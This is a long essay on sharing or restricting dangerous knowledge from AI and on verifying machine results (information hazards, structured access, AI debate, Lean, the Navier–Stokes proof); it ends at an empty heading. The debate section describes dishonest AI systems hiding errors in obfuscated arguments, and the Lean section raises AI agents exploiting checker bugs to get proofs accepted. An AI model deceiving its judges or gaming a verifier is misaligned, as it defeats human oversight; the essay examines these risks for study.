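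### Dangerous knowledge and the resilience argument

Some knowledge could help a few people kill a great many. For such knowledge, the economic argument for sharing becomes an argument against it, because instructions for making a deadly virus would also cost nothing to copy, and nobody could take them back. Advocates of wide access have to explain why the danger wouldn't outweigh the benefits.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reply that society should rely mainly on resilience, its ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They propose this approach to catastrophic risks in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and defend it at more length in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, both from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that restrictions can't hold for long. Governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons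 because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. But the main techniques for building AI are well known, and in their view open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. To enforce a ban, a government would have to decide which models people could publish or use, and tighten its control as the technology improved.

Their best evidence comes from computer security. Programs called fuzzers feed software huge numbers of strange inputs until it crashes, which can reveal a flaw that an attacker could use. Fuzzers have long been far better at this than unaided people, and anyone can download them. They have become a standard tool for defenders, who have the advantage of knowing their own systems. AI seems to be following the same path. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives its author's own views, describes a series of disclosures that some people called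 "Black October". Frontier AI systems had found serious flaws in the internet's basic software, and the disclosures were meant to get them repaired before attackers could use them.

Kapoor and Narayanan also compare AI with encryption. The American government once feared that encryption would let criminals communicate in secret, so it restricted the export of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. It later lifted most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The example shows that governments can exaggerate a danger, but encryption mostly protects its users, and instructions for making a virus offer no such protection.

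Supporters of open-weight models add that companies and governments have more computing power than most criminals. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in 2024 that if everybody has access to similar models, these larger organisations can use them to hold smaller attackers in check. This is plausible where defenders act quickly, but they can be slow to install a fix even when one exists. Microsoft released a fix for a Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disrupt about a third of NHS trusts in England, many of which hadn't updated their computers.

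Biology is harder still. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attack takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments can therefore screen orders for synthetic DNA, keep track of dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI. But if someone released a new virus, no one could protect everybody overnight. Covid vaccines were developed in record time, but the first fully tested one was approved almost 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published.

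Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, agrees that dangerous capabilities will spread, but in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* she criticises open-source advocates who think this settles the matter. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance in the best models and its arrival in widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", and says people should use it to build defences. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes a similar position on open-weight models. It supports investment in public readiness and openness where people can manage the risks, but warns that even well-meant openness can undermine safety if nobody can monitor and respond to misuse.

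Kapoor and Narayanan criticise restrictions on access, but they partly agree with this position. They accept that limits could help in the short run by giving defenders more time, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They would use that time to help such places find their own weaknesses with AI. They also admit that the American government has so far done little to build resilience. This is a serious problem for their argument, because a dangerous capability could become available to everyone before the defences are ready.

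## The case for restricting dangerous knowledge

If a dangerous discovery could reach everyone before the defences are ready, one answer is to stop it spreading. Most people already accept this in some cases. Hardly anyone wants the full design of a nuclear warhead in a public library, even though the design is accurate and taxpayers paid for it. Supporters of restriction think advanced AI could discover more knowledge like this, and that sharing it with everyone would include sharing it with the few people who want to kill as many others as they can.

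### How true information can do harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information could cause harm or help someone cause it. It lists more than thirty kinds, some as minor as film spoilers. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, while an idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a capable person can work out. For example, when the United States bombed Hiroshima in 1945, physicists everywhere learned that an atomic bomb could work, which some had doubted.

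An attention hazard arises when somebody points out which of many known things is the most dangerous. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that the group had learned of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

An AI system could create all three hazards. It could write out the details of a weapon, suggest the idea for one, or pick the most promising method from thousands of published papers. The kind of search that led Don Swanson to fish oil might also produce dangerous knowledge by combining papers that are harmless on their own, and a censor who read those papers one at a time would find nothing to remove.

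Trying to keep something secret can also draw attention to it. In the 1980s the British government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former intelligence officer, and it became a bestseller. Similarly, if a model answers 99 questions about a virus and refuses the hundredth, the user can guess that the hundredth is the important one.

Bostrom distinguishes two risks. One is that a particular enemy will learn something. The other, which he calls a development hazard, is that progress in a field will give people in general a dangerous new ability. Armies have long experience of guarding against the first, but in a development hazard the harm may come from a careless ally or from the discoverer.

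He says that the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it rather than impose secrecy, and that people may invest too little in finding and sharing knowledge. He also suggests that the best reason to reject all limits on inquiry might itself be an information hazard, because exceptions could weaken the fragile habit of telling the truth. For example, a government that has suppressed a paper about a virus may find it easier to suppress one about air pollution.

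### When one discovery would be enough

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck, and people cannot uninvent a technology once they have it.

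His main example is an alternative history in which an atomic bomb needed only some glass, a piece of metal and a battery, instead of enriched uranium or plutonium. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, couldn't have persuaded other physicists to stop their research without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had closed every physics department, the physicists would have wondered what the danger was, and some would have guessed.

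Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless people first leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (now over a billion people) or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from secretly preparing a crime, and countries have no reliable way to solve problems together. People also have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them greatly. If one person in a million were willing to do this, there would be about 8,000 such people.

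Whether one discovery would be enough to devastate civilisation depends on how easy it is to use and how much damage each use does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could spend the year making a disease that kills billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. A weaker weapon could be just as bad if anyone could make it in an afternoon, because hundreds of people might each destroy a city. Either disaster would happen only if there were no good defence, or none that people could put in place in time.

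He calls this a Type-1 vulnerability, and restricting knowledge could do most to prevent this kind. Secrecy does less against a Type-2a vulnerability, in which a few powerful states have strong reasons to do something devastating. A way of finding missile submarines could start a nuclear war even if only two governments knew it. A Type-2b vulnerability involves no secret. Huge numbers of people each do a little damage for a small gain, as they would in a much worse version of global warming.

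Secrecy leaves fewer people able to find mistakes, so it could even increase the risk of a Type-0 vulnerability, in which a technology destroys its inventors by accident. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to release the energy of 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing.

Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. But the potential loss is so large that even a small probability that it is true could justify some restrictions.

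### Why a secret with many keepers gets out

Suppose that 100 laboratories have the same dangerous finding, and each independently has a 1% chance of releasing it. The chance that all of them keep it secret is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 63%. With 300 laboratories, it would be about 95%.

Dangerous knowledge can be released even when everyone who holds it means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine people who all want what is best for everyone but make random errors in judging whether a release would do good. Because any one of them can release the knowledge alone, the most optimistic person decides for everybody, however cautious the others are. If the release's true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, one person acting alone would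 wrongly think it beneficial about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%.

In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* figured out how the hydrogen bomb worked, which only four governments were thought to know. Its staff believed secrecy was prolonging the Cold War. The American government got a court order to stop them from publishing, but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

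In practice, the laboratories' decisions would not be independent. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) acknowledge in a note that dependence between decisions would make the model much more complex. Simple cases show how much this dependence matters. If all 100 laboratories always made the same decision, the chance of a release would be 1%, as it is for a single laboratory. If ten companies each decided for ten laboratories, there would be only ten independent decisions, and the chance would be just under 10%.

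Laboratories can also make the same decisions because of the findings themselves. Suppose nine findings out of ten look so frightening that no laboratory would release them, while each laboratory has a 10% chance of releasing the tenth. Each laboratory would still release 1% of findings on average. But the tenth finding would almost certainly get out, so a finding picked at random would have about a 10% chance of being released.

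Agreement among laboratories therefore makes a leak less likely, but it can also mean that nobody notices a mistake. If all 100 laboratories used the same AI model to check a finding, and the model wrongly classified it as safe, they might all release it.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this situation be less willing to act alone. They could discuss the decision, follow existing laws, or hold a vote and accept the result. If they can't communicate, each could act only when the benefits look large. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and kept the pause until a conference the next year settled on safety rules.

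This principle could also have kept some secrets that the public needed to know. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971, but most of the officials who could have leaked them would presumably have voted against doing so. One solution is to also count the likely votes of outsiders. That is easier for government misconduct than for a virus, because outsiders can't judge a dangerous finding unless somebody tells them about it. The 2013 version suggests that experts could imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew. It also warns that the principle could help already powerful groups act together.

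The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues admit their principle of conformity might not have done good in the past, when mavericks were responsible for much important progress. That is a good reason not to apply the principle to most of science. But hardly any of those mavericks could have killed a billion people, so their record is weak evidence about discoveries that could kill that many.

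### When publishing helps attackers more than defenders

Publishing a weakness informs defenders as well as attackers. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain how to tell which side gains more. Attackers gain little if they would have found the knowledge anyway, or if they lack the skill and equipment to use it. Defenders gain a lot if publication leads more people to look for a solution, a good solution exists, and it is easy to put in place everywhere.

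Software flaws often meet these conditions. Attackers may well find a flaw on their own, so secrecy gives limited protection. The software's maker can often write a fix in weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Researchers therefore usually warn the maker first and publish later. Some organisations are slow to install fixes, as the WannaCry attack showed, but they can protect themselves once a fix is available.

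Some knowledge can help attackers more than defenders. Vaccines against a new virus take time to develop, as they did with Covid, and some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against at all. There is still no vaccine for HIV, which scientists identified in 1983. Nuclear weapons are an even clearer case, because the design of a uranium enrichment machine doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from the key to one of its doors. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publishing a flaw in computer security usually leads to a fix, but the only complete solution to this one was for buildings all over the world to give up master keys.

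The people who gain most from a publication can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this a "Goldilocks zone". Normally the most expert attackers are outside this zone, since they could have made the discovery on their own. In the "Einstein case", only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, so even very capable attackers benefit from publication.

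A discovery that only the most advanced AI system could make would be an extreme version of the Einstein case. Nobody could say that attackers would have found it anyway, so the argument for secrecy would be unusually strong. But the argument weakens as soon as other people have systems that are nearly as good, which may happen soon if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that open-weight models are only months behind.

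Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should decide whether to publish a result by asking what decision they would want the whole field to make. Researchers often justify publishing by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same result, but Shevlane and Dafoe think they should ignore this. Otherwise every group could use the same excuse, and the result would come out even if all of them thought it should stay secret.

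Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that a significant share of AI research helps attackers more than it helps defenders. Their main reason is that AI can imitate people, and it is hard to change how people live. Criminals had already used an AI-generated voice to impersonate a chief executive over the phone. To protect themselves completely, people would have to stop trusting familiar voices. However, this comparison covers only security, and Shevlane and Dafoe say that the other benefits of publishing could outweigh the harm.

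Caution can also turn out to be unnecessary. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University soon made their own version to show that holding it back was futile. OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm, though delaying a model that could find medicines might do more.

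### Leaving knowledge unfound, or finding it later

Dangerous knowledge cannot leak if nobody discovers it. Bostrom favours avoiding research on a few especially dangerous subjects, though he thinks trying to stop all technological progress would be hopeless, and catastrophic if it succeeded. For example, he would discourage research into easier ways to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for bombs being easier to build. AI developers could likewise leave some information about dangerous viruses out of a model's training data, or refuse to run certain searches.

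In many subjects, useful knowledge is harder to separate from dangerous knowledge. A program that predicts which molecules are poisonous helps chemists design safe medicines, but it could also help a poisoner. When an AI system runs a search by itself, nobody may see a dangerous result coming in time to stop it.

A less drastic option is to change the order in which discoveries arrive, by slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Bostrom calls this "differential technological development". It could work even if somebody will eventually invent everything possible. A new way to alter viruses would be much less dangerous if cities could already detect an outbreak within days and factories were ready to make a vaccine.

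Delay also keeps both options open, since people can still publish a secret next year. The harm it does depends on what else the knowledge is good for. If the same discovery would cure a fatal disease, patients will die during the delay. Defenders may also need to study a danger to prepare for it, so it often makes sense to tell a small group of them first. And a delay achieves little if no defence is possible. Supporters of a delay should therefore say what they are waiting for and when they will review the decision, or the delay may become permanent by default.

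### Letting people use a system without giving it away

In a 2022 paper, Shevlane proposed "structured access" as an alternative to giving people an AI model outright. The developer lets people use the model but keeps its parameters private, to retain control it would lose by publishing them. Bostrom had suggested something similar for biology. A few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order, and nobody else could buy the machines that make it.

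Structured access lets a developer give different people different abilities, which is known as tiered access. A schoolchild could ask how vaccines work, a hospital could get help diagnosing a rare infection, and vaccine researchers could ask about the virus itself once the developer had checked their identity and laboratory. If somebody stole the model's parameters or published an equally capable model, these restrictions would no longer help and would mainly inconvenience the people who obeyed them.

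Ordinary users would notice the system mostly when it refused their requests. Deciding which requests to refuse is difficult because a vaccine researcher and a terrorist may ask exactly the same question. Imagine 10 million requests about dangerous diseases, of which 100 come from people who intend harm. If a filter blocks 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it would stop 99 harmful requests and about 100,000 honest ones, or roughly 1,000 honest requests for each harmful one. Blocking that many honest requests might be justified to prevent a pandemic, though not to prevent fake restaurant reviews. Checking users' identities could greatly reduce the number of honest researchers the filter blocks.

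The unilateralist's curse applies to refusals too. If 20 companies offer equally capable models and 19 refuse a request, the user can go to the twentieth. Refusals therefore work best when few companies have the capability or when all of them follow the same rules. Both conditions also make it easier for a small group to control what everybody else can know.

Bostrom accepts that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that access to secrets gives insiders status and power, so it is unsurprising that they see publication as a danger. An AI company has a further motive for secrecy, because it can sell a discovery it has called too dangerous to publish. The power to refuse access would be easier to trust if an independent body wrote the rules, published as much of its reasoning as it safely could and heard appeals.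 That body would also have to consider people outside famous universities. A doctor in a small rural clinic might be the first to see a new disease, but find it hardest to prove that she could be trusted with information about it.

### What openness does to a race

A company that keeps a dangerous model to itself can still choose how much to reveal about how it built the model. In "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development" (2017), Bostrom argued that greater openness would mostly be good in the short term, since more people could use and improve new methods. He found the longer-term effects harder to judge, because openness helps competitors catch up.

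Suppose the leading developer is two years ahead and needs one year to make its system safe. It can take that year and still finish first. If it has published so much that its lead is only three months, it must either skip most of the safety work or let a less careful competitor overtake it. Bostrom worried that openness about code, scientific methods and perhaps capabilities could produce this kind of race just as AI was becoming most powerful.

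However, a developer with a two-year lead might use it to take power or keep the benefits for itself. Openness makes that less likely and brings new medicines to people sooner. Bostrom noted that the right choice may depend on whether one cares mostly about people alive today or gives equal weight to all future generations. Some people alive today will die if progress is slow, while future generations would lose everything in a catastrophe.

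He thought that openness about safety methods and goals was probably good on either view. If a company publishes a way to make its model refuse dangerous requests, its competitors can adopt it without learning how to build a better model. Outsiders can also judge a company more easily if they know what it is trying to do. But sharing safety methods is not always easy to separate from sharing ways to build better models, because a method that makes a model more obedient may also make it more useful and profitable.

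### If the secret gets out anyway

Restricting knowledge no longer helps once everyone knows an easy way to cause mass destruction. Threats of punishment will not deter people who are willing to die. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of such people might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker or thousands, and halving the number prevents it only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one.

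For the worst cases, he concludes that states would need to watch everyone closely enough to stop an attack during its preparation. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck that sends video and sound to computers, which look for suspicious behaviour. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 a year per person, or less than 1% of world output. Every country would have to take part, because an attack from any country that refused could kill people everywhere.

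Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could protect a dictator from rebellion or let an intolerant majority control private life, and he does not say whether the protection would be worth that risk. But he warns against waiting until the danger appears, because building the system would take years and a newly published discovery might leave only days to respond. Governments could build it in advance and leave it mostly switched off, though a future government could switch it on for other reasons.

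The essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* accepts that the urn may contain black balls but argues that worldwide state surveillance would not help. The danger of abuse is a serious objection to Bostrom's plan and a reason to try narrower restrictions first. Monitoring a few companies that make DNA or run the most capable AI models is far less intrusive than putting a camera on eight billion people. These measures would not stop every catastrophe, and they have to work before the knowledge spreads.

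## Whether results can be relied on before anyone understands them

Anyone who receives a machine's discovery, whether a vetted researcher or a member of the public, has to decide whether to believe it. If nobody can explain the result, they need another way to check it. Mathematicians and computer scientists have very good ways to do this, but doctors and most other scientists have weaker ones.

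### Checking a calculation without repeating it

People can check some solutions without knowing how they were found. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished one in a minute. Similarly, an ordinary computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way for it to recover the primes from their product.

Some long calculations can be checked without doing them again. One common example is the multiplication of matrices, which are tables of numbers. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check the product that is much faster than repeating the multiplication. To get one entry of the product, a computer pairs the numbers in a row of the first table with those in a column of the second, multiplies each pair and adds up the results. If both tables have 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, the product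 has 100 million entries, and each takes 10,000 multiplications, for a total of a trillion.

Suppose a machine outputs table C as the product of tables A and B. The checker tosses a coin 10,000 times to make a list of 0s and 1s. She multiplies B by the list, pairing each row with it in the same way as before, and then multiplies A by the result. Separately, she multiplies C by her original list. If C is right, the two results must match. One round takes about 300 million multiplications.

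A small example shows how the check can catch an error. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the machine gives the last number as 51. If the coin tosses produce the list (0, 1), B turns it into (6, 8) and A turns that into (22, 50). The claimed product gives (22, 51), so the checker knows it is wrong. If the tosses produce (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43) and she misses the error. Two of the four possible lists, (0, 1) and (1, 1), expose it.

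Each round has at most a 50% chance of missing an error, whatever the size of the table. Any wrong entry in C is multiplied by one digit of the random list, and whatever the other digits are, the two calculations can agree in that row for at most one of that digit's two possible values. After 20 rounds with fresh coin tosses, the chance of missing an error is at most 1 in 2^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. The 20 rounds take about 6 billion multiplications, which is 0.6% of the work of multiplying the tables in the ordinary way.

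The test works even if the machine picks false numbers to get past it, as long as it can't predict the coin tosses. If it predicted that the list in the example would be (1, 0), it could put any false numbers in the second column and still pass.

### Questioning a more powerful machine

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a checker with limited abilities questions a prover who may be far more powerful. For example, a colour-blind man has two balls that look the same to him, and a friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He can test this by hiding the balls behind his back, secretly tossing a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asking her whether he did. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and would have about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers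 he can be confident that the balls differ, although he still can't see the difference.

A checker can test much bigger claims with a similar method. Suppose a machine reports the sum of a formula's values over every way of setting its 100 variables to 0 or 1. That sum has about 10^30 terms, so no person or computer could repeat the calculation. The checker asks for a short formula that gives the sum over the other 99 variables for any value of the first. She confirms that this formula's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total. Then she picks a large random number, substitutes it for the first variable, and asks the machine to show that the short formula's value at that number is correct.

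If the claimed total was false, the short formula must be false too, because the correct formula's values would not have added up to that total. Two different formulas of this kind agree at only a few numbers, so at a random number the false one almost certainly gives a false value. The machine must then prove another false claim, about a sum over 99 variables. After 100 rounds no variables remain, and the checker can calculate the value of the original formula herself and compare it with the machine's last claim.

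Building on this method, Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that an interactive proof exists for every question a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. But the prover may need an astronomical amount of time, and the question must have an exact mathematical form, which nobody can give to a question like "Is this drug safe for children?"

### Debate between AI systems

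*AI safety via debate*, a 2018 paper by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes a way to check answers to questions asked in ordinary language. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person who knows less than either of them decides which one won. The method relies on the hope that a lie is easier to expose than to defend.

Suppose two systems disagree about the total of a billion payments, and a judge has no time to add them up. The first system has to state the total for each half of the payments. If its overall total is wrong, at least one of those two totals is wrong too, and the second system points to it. The first system then has to split that half in two and do the same again. After 30 rounds they disagree about a single payment, and the judge can check the receipt.

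This works because the honest system can always identify which half is wrong. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which neither side can. For example, a dishonest system might defend a bridge design with 10,000 small steps, each of which looks sound. The honest system's simulation shows the bridge collapsing, so at least one step must be wrong, but the system can't find which. If there is only one bad step, picking at random gives it a 1 in 10,000 chance. It can tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest system could make the same complaint about a correct argument.

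Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution in 2025. One system breaks its claim into parts, and the other estimates the probability that each part is true, without having to identify the false one. They proved that systems do better by being honest under these rules if the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. Long chains of reasoning can easily fail to meet that condition. If 10,000 independent steps are each 99.99% reliable instead of 100%, the chance that all of them are right falls to 37%.

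In one early experiment, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had AI systems debate questions about stories that the human judges had not read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had no help. But the answers were in the stories, and the debaters could quote passages that software confirmed as genuine. Quotations would rarely settle a dispute about a new theory of cancer as easily.

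### What happened with the four-colour theorem

A formal proof avoids hidden flaws because a computer checks every step. Mathematicians took decades to accept this sort of help from computers. The four-colour theorem was the first case where they had to decide whether to trust a proof that nobody could check by hand.

A proof can be wrong even when people think they understand it. Mathematicians could follow Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four color theorem, and they accepted it for 11 years until Percy Heawood found a mistake.

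In their proof, Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and argued that this map would have to contain at least one. They then used a computer to show that, for each arrangement, one could replace it with something smaller, colour the smaller map with four colours, and adapt the colouring to the original. The smallest map that needs five colours would therefore need only four, which is impossible, so no such map exists.

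Appel and Haken's 1976 proof of the four-color theorem took more than 1,000 hours of computer time, and many mathematicians disliked having to trust the computer. But the best-known mistake found later was in the part Appel and Haken had done by hand, and they published a corrected version in 1989. Neil Robertson and three colleagues started to check the original proof, gave up, and made their own in the 1990s with only 633 arrangements. In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a formal proof that covered both the list of arrangements and the computer's work. People could then trust a general-purpose checker that many others had tested on other mathematics, instead of a program written for this one theorem.

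### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a checker of the same sort. Leonardo de Moura began it at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer programs work as intended. Lean treats a statement as a description and a proof as an object that fits it. A proof of "if A, then B" is a procedure that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. For example, no even number above 2 is prime. To apply this rule to 10, the code must supply proofs that 10 is even and that it is above 2. Lean rejects the step if either proof is missing.

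A small part of the program, called the kernel, does this checking. Its verdict doesn't depend on whether a professor or an AI model wrote the proof, or on how many attempts failed first. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that AI models are statistical, whereas the kernel is old-fashioned software that follows its rules literally.

Until recently, few people had the time to use Lean for serious research. The mathematician Floris van Doorn told Spektrum that a one-page textbook proof took days or even weeks to put into code. Volunteers on larger projects worked from a "blueprint", which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as a map of all the statements in a proof and how they depend on one another. Software engineers with a few spare hours at the weekend each took on one of the statements.

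AI systems changed this in the summer of 2026. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude took 11 days to write a formal proof of the theorem, with 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that by November Anthropic could do the same job in 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math has since formalised the classification of finite simple groups, the enormous proof that about a hundred people had divided among themselves. Axiom says the work turned up 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

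However, a machine formalisation can contain mistakes even when Lean accepts every line of it. In May, Meta claimed to have put 26 mathematics textbooks into formal code, but the result turned out to be full of errors.

### What Lean cannot check

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but not that the statement is what people meant. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers. If somebody left out "positive", the statement would be false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and Lean would reject any proof of it. A mistake that makes a statement trivially true is more dangerous, because Lean will accept the proof. For example, a theorem about every number that is both even and odd is very easy to prove, because there are no such numbers. Lean also gives some ordinary symbols unusual meanings. It treats 1 divided by 0 as 0, for example, so a formula copied from a textbook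 may mean something slightly different in code.

A person therefore has to read the statement and the definitions behind it. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, but the reader must know both the mathematics and the programming language. One reader of Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) objected to the idea that AI has made learning Lean unnecessary, because people who don't know the language can't know what they have formalised.

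noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists two other things to look for. The author of a proof may have added an axiom of their own, which means they have assumed something instead of proving it. They may also have left a gap marked with the word "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a statement for the time being. Lean has a command that lists every axiom behind a theorem, and it reveals both. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms.

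Finally, the kernel may have a bug. Lean has had bugs, although another reader of Computational Complexity had heard from better-informed people that they seem to matter only when somebody deliberately exploits them. A third reader thought an unsupervised swarm of AI agents might do that. This is a reasonable worry, because training rewards a model for getting its proofs accepted, even when a bug is the reason. The usual precaution is to check the proof with several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, since they are unlikely to share a bug.

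### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. The problem is whether, according to these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that it can. In the proof, a fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it. A vortex spirals inward, getting longer and thinner, and its speed grows without limit although its total energy stays finite. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and the model GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean and checking it.

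Along with the code, OpenAI released a 166-page paper for people to read. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the paper was correct but had learned very little from it. According to Quanta Magazine, the code was one of the main reasons for their confidence.

A month later, Alexander Bastounis, Fabrizio Circelli and Anders Hansen reported that the paper and the code contain different proofs. Reed (2026), in *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift in Openai Navier-stokes Proof Error*, places the mismatch in Lemma 8.6, an intermediate result, where one version has "m + 4" and the other has "m + 5". The team noticed it after two weeks of detailed checking. OpenAI has confirmed the discrepancy. According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, it makes the solution neither right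 nor wrong.

Lean checks only the proof in the code, which can differ from the proof in the paper. If the final statement in the code matches the official problem, the problem is solved, even if the paper contains a mistake. But people who want to learn from the paper can't assume that Lean has checked its argument. The change in Lemma 8.6 may be harmless, or the paper may contain an error that the model fixed only in the code.

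A mistake in the final statement would matter much more. OpenAI explains that the hard part was making the fluid's own motion cause the breakdown, without adding an infinite force by hand. If the code had accidentally allowed an infinite force, Lean could have accepted a valid proof of an uninteresting result. Hansen's team has not claimed that this happened.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Hansen, 2026) also argues that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing, so as to translate it faithfully into code, is harder than deciding whether any given computer program will eventually stop. No program can decide that for every possible program. The paper's result covers all possible texts, so it rules out a translator that never fails. It doesn't rule out checking a particular translation, just as people can still see that a simple program will finish. The mismatch in Lemma 8.6 is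 better evidence of a practical problem.

The problem will probably recur, because researchers have begun to publish the code first. According to Computational Complexity, they use Lean as a "time-stamp" to claim a theorem before writing it up properly. When OpenAI's Boris Alexeev formally proved a version of another statement that Alpöge had announced, the mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that people were becoming confident the statement was correct, but had only begun to work out how the formal proof related to Alpöge's own.

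### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that the same kind of internal model had written. They fall into 372 families, each of which may include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and most results took the equivalent of about three hours of computing in ChatGPT Pro.

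Lean had checked only some of the results. Techno-Science (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal proof, while Quanta Magazine gives about a third. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. OpenAI warned that some of the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

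The first errors emerged within a day of release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on, so OpenAI withdrew all three. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), they belonged to a group without Lean proofs. OpenAI also corrected proofs, assumptions and citations in 14 other manuscripts. It says it found the problems in an internal audit.

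Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but that counts only the errors people found in a day, and nobody can carefully read hundreds of research papers in that time. The true error rate among the unformalised results could be much higher.

Even a low error rate can cause trouble when results build on one another. If a new theorem depends on 20 papers, and each has an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is only 67%. Human mathematics has the same weakness, but people usually publish slowly enough for others to find errors before much depends on them. A machine that produces hundreds of papers at once could use a bad result in dozens of others before anybody reads it. It would therefore make sense to formalise the most relied-upon results first, and to describe the rest as claims until they are formalised too.

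Mathematicians also want to know whether a theorem is new and whether it matters, and Techno-Science points out that checking a proof in Lean can't establish either.

### The Riemann proof

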